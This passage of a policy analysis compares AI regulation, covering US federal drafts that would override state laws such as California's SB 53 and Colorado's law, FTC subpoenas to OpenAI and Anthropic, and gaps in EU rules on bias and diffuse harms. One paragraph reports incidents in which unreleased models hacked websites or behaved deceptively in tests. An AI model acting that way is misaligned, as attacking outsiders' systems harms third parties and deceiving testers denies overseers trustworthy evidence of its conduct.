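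The House draft would mostly replace one set of rules on catastrophic risk with another, rather than trade protection from present harms for protection from catastrophes. The state laws most clearly aimed at the development of models, such as SB 53, address catastrophic risk. Colorado's new law deals mainly with how companies use AI to make decisions, so much of it might survive.

A Senate draft from September could do more to bring the two concerns into conflict. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. If the bill overrode state laws on discrimination and its duty of care covered only physical danger, people would lose protection from discrimination as part of a deal on physical safety, which would be good evidence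 of crowding out. If the federal duty also covered discrimination, the whole country could end up with something close to what Colorado gave up. Both bills were drafts, so the details could change.

### Consumer law reaches the frontier

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, is examining safety incidents at frontier companies under existing law. On 14 October 2026 it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents in an inquiry it had begun that summer. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

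The FTC's document demands to large AI companies each ran to more than 50 pages (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). They covered records of security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. On 26 October, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

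The inquiry followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. AI safety researchers worry about such incidents, but the FTC is relying on its ordinary power to act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. It could be deceptive for a company to advertise strong safeguards while its own records showed that they often failed. An unreleased model's attack on a stranger's website is harder to treat as deception, since the company may have promised the website's owner nothing. The FTC would probably have to argue that the company's carelessness was unfair, which means showing that it caused or was likely to cause consumers substantial harm they couldn't reasonably avoid.

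Other officials are applying similar laws to present harms. On the same day as the FTC's demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about how safe its chatbot was. Concerns about present harms and loss of control seem to complement each other here more than they compete. A false statement about safeguards may matter both to a parent and to someone worried about loss of control, so evidence from one case could help in the other.

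Consumer law gives companies a reason to be honest about risks, but it imposes no general duty to look for them before release. A company that makes few promises is also less likely to face a charge of deception. An investigation doesn't establish that anyone broke the law.

### What falls between the laws

Separate laws do avoid one form of competition. Californian lawmakers didn't have to decide whether discrimination was as serious as a biological weapon, and nobody had to remove a catastrophe from SB 53 to make room for bias. But when each concern has its own law, each law also needs its own supporters, and opponents can defeat the weaker one alone. Some harms then get little attention from anyone:

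| Harm | EU code | California's SB 53 | Colorado's law from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | Always assessed | Covered above the threshold | Not covered |
| Manipulation of voters | Always assessed if large-scale | Not covered | Not covered |
| Biased loan decisions | Fully assessed only if the company finds the risk systemic | Not covered | Explanations, but no duty of care |
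| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | Fully assessed only if the company finds the risk systemic | Not covered | Not covered |
| Mass unemployment | Fully assessed only if the company finds the risk systemic | Not covered | Not covered |

The EU has more laws to fill such gaps, as the drafters of its code pointed out. Hiring software, for example, comes under the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems. But CDT went through the laws that the drafters had named and found that each leaves something out:

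- Many products built on a general-purpose model don't count as high-risk, and the makers of those that do only have to reduce risks that they can reasonably address through their own design or information.
- Data protection law applies to some models and not others, depending on whether a model counts as anonymous.
- The Digital Services Act makes only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU assess risks to rights.
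- The Digital Markets Act covers only companies that the EU has designated as gatekeepers, and doesn't require them to assess risks to rights at all.

A general chatbot that gives women worse career advice than men might escape all of these. Its developer could decide that the bias isn't specific to advanced capabilities, and a small company that builds a product on the model might not know about the bias or be able to remove it. CDT notes that under the March draft, developers had to document how they looked for bias but didn't have to tell the companies using their models.

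The Ada Lovelace Institute compares general-purpose models to car engines, which regulators check once instead of in every car that uses them. The comparison works well for faults in the model itself, such as a prejudice against a dialect, but less well for harms that depend on how people use the model. An engine inspector can't tell whether a particular driver will speed, and a developer can't foresee every decision that an employer will make with its model. For discrimination, it would make sense for both developers and the organizations that use their models to have duties, with developers obliged to share what they know.

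Responsibility is hardest to assign for slow harms that many models cause together. The EU code lists concentration of power among its examples, and the ability to replace people at most kinds of work would plausibly count as a high-impact capability. But each company assesses only the risks from its own model. If ten companies each released a model that replaced 3% of a country's workers, each might reasonably judge its model's effect manageable, even though together the models could replace 30% of workers.
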